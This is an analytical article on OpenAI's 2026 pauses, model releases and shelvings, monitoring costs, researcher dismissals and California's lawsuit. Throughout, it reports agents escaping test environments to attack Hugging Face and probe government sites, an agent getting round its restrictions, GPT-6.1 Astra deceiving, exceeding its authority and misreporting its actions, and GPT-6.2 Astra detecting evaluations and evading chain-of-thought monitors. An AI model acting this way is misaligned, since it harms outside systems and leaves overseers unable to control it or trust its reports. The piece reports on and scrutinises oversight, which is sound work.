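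In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of this, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI therefore had no product to hold back at first, and it paused training instead.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had found | What it did |
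|---|---|---|
| From July | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Paused some training of upcoming models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| Early September | Astra had reached Critical, but its new safeguards were good enough | Released it as GPT-6 Astra, with limits |
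| 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training had got past its restrictions | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and more likely to exceed its instructions | Confirmed that it was shelving the model |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra had mixed results | Released it |

### The August slowdown

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next major model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at that level even during development, so continuing as before would have broken the company's own policy. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model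 because of its hacking ability. OpenAI still intended to release Astra eventually.

As TNW pointed out, OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The finding came about a week after the reported closure of the Preparedness team, and the company was still using the thresholds it had published in 2025. The slowdown is therefore better evidence that the old rules still had an effect than that the new team structure worked well.

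Astra went on sale in the first days of September, about four weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had not given a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, but OpenAI was using runs of that kind for future versions of Astra. This pause, the longest, therefore probably delayed later models more than the one released in September.

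OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a sum. Smaller-scale research seems to have carried on at a good pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

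OpenAI also fell behind less than it might have, because its main rival, Anthropic, paused some work too. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

### The conditions on GPT-6 Astra

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were strong enough for release. The company first gave a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking skills. It planned to use a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend access later to more people who defend computer systems.

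OpenAI also published some of the test results behind its decision. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though other safeguards might have stopped some of the requests the models didn't refuse. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

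OpenAI accepted some commercial harm from the safeguards, whose interruptions are a nuisance for the business customers it most wanted to attract. It warned users that the automatic checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When the monitor flags an agent as possibly exceeding its authority, a ChatGPT or Codex user may have to approve the next step. For developers using the API, the task stops.

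The monitor depends partly on reading the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out as it works. In an essay published days after the release, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Kahn adds that models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate this written reasoning. OpenAI had other protections, but it was relying partly on this monitor when it released its most dangerous model yet.

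The safety restrictions didn't deter customers, and a shortage of computing capacity limited sales more visibly than the restrictions did. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of Astra was straining its computing capacity.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

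In late September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company made the decision on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites that summer. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI later said it had paused training from 20 September because an agent in training had got around its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot that day. An automated monitor detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work.

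OpenAI still sold new models despite the training pause. It launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the same week, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra was different because OpenAI held back a model it had already planned to sell through ChatGPT and Codex in October. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which covered staying within its authority and reporting what it had done. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it that day.

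Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said its latest model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont says OpenAI delayed the model, while Ray (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release it. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

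Jain explained the decision in public, but she may not have made it. If she did, that would count against the fear that safety staff inside the research division would lose such arguments, because her boss, Mia Glaese, is responsible for both research and safety and could have overruled her. But everyone may have agreed.

The findings about GPT-6.1 Astra gave OpenAI a commercial reason for caution as well as a safety one, so they are a weaker test of whether it would resist commercial pressure. Companies buy agents so that they can hand over work without watching every step, and OpenAI could lose those customers if an agent exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it did. Astra's hacking skills in August were more of a danger to other people than to the buyer, so OpenAI was probably more tempted to ignore that finding.

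OpenAI also made the decision when people were paying unusual attention to AI safety. Greg Brockman was due at a White House meeting of AI executives the next day, and Altman had cited safety that month as a reason to delay the listing. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

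The cost of shelving the model is uncertain. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 20% below internal expectations, a shortfall of roughly $1 billion a month. Shelving the model might explain some of the gap, but so might competition or the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most two months beyond the original October date for an upgrade. The company reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions.

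In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes less reassuring findings from OpenAI's safety document for the model. The new model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good test results are less reliable if a model can detect a test, because it may behave differently in ordinary use.

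Of the Astra releases, GPT-6.2 Astra comes closest to one made despite bad findings. OpenAI had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for misreporting its actions, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a related, though apparently milder, fault. There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, because GPT-6.1 Astra had also become more likely to exceed its authority, while GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions. But outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to check that OpenAI hadn't lowered its standard after missing its October date.

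OpenAI hasn't named the person who approved the release. On 18 November, it described its general procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* and acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. A model has to pass one safety review before staff can use it for ordinary work and another before the public can use it. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient.

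"Slower" here means slower than OpenAI would otherwise have moved. Between September and November it released at least five models: GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, then GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Gangwar still described the company's pace as "breakneck" when writing about the cancelled model.

### What OpenAI spent on safety

In August, OpenAI estimated that its safety monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. At that rate, a group of agents using 10,000 chips would need about 2,000 more for monitoring. That is a lot for a company that was turning away subscribers because it lacked chips. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to almost all use of its most advanced models, inside and outside the company.

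The monitoring figure is an operating cost and excludes alignment research, so it isn't comparable with the 20% of compute OpenAI once promised its superalignment team.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much compute its alignment researchers get or how many people work on safety, so outsiders can't tell whether the summer's departures left those teams smaller.

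### What the delays can't show

The August slowdown and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra show that someone at OpenAI could still stop a product, but not that the July reorganisation helped. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have responded to the same findings under the old structure, and it had just been through a very public failure that would have made almost any management more careful.

The record also leaves out dangers that OpenAI never found. If its models had ten serious faults, and staff found six and delayed a product each time, outsiders would see a company that acted on every finding, even though products with the other four faults were released on schedule.

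Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff failed to notice for weeks that its agents were misbehaving, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In early September, evidence emerged that a different group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident that Kahn says the company had failed to disclose.

TNW proposed in August that the real test would be whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. The results are mixed. OpenAI announced the September training pause itself, but five days after it began, if the company's later dates are right. The Journal revealed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI confirmed it. Outsiders also supplied some of the information about the agents' behaviour on government sites. The AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education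 website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported it.

### The October dismissals

Safety findings also depend on staff who are willing to report them. On 8 October three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's leaders about their dismissal. The company replied the next morning that it had parted with them "last week" after an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The dismissals therefore came at about the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though there is no evidence that the two are connected.

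The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, but that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

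Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has good reasons to protect some information, such as details that would help people steal or misuse its models. Outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed, and neither is public.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. A researcher with a worrying result might now hesitate to discuss it with METR, one of two outside organisations that published their own investigations of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has an internal alternative. According to 日本時事新聞, the company's policy lets any employee propose that it disclose an incident, and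 if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. But OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members.

The dismissals are stronger evidence of a problem than the departures in July and August, because these three researchers didn't choose to leave. But the dismissals aren't an example of OpenAI releasing a model against its safety staff's advice, and no public account identifies a finding about a particular product that the company suppressed by dismissing the researchers.

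### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court has yet to test the allegation, but California's attorney general had signed the 2025 memorandum on OpenAI's safety duties.

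In September OpenAI said it believed the safeguards it was then using on its public products would have prevented the attack. The company can argue that it had built effective protections, but California can answer that OpenAI didn't apply them where they were needed. The agents were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

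The attack happened before the reported closure of the Preparedness team, so California could win its lawsuit without showing that the closure made OpenAI less safe. The lawsuit might still produce better evidence about how the company makes these decisions. If it gets far enough, the state could demand internal documents and question executives under oath about what OpenAI's staff knew and who had the authority to stop the tests.
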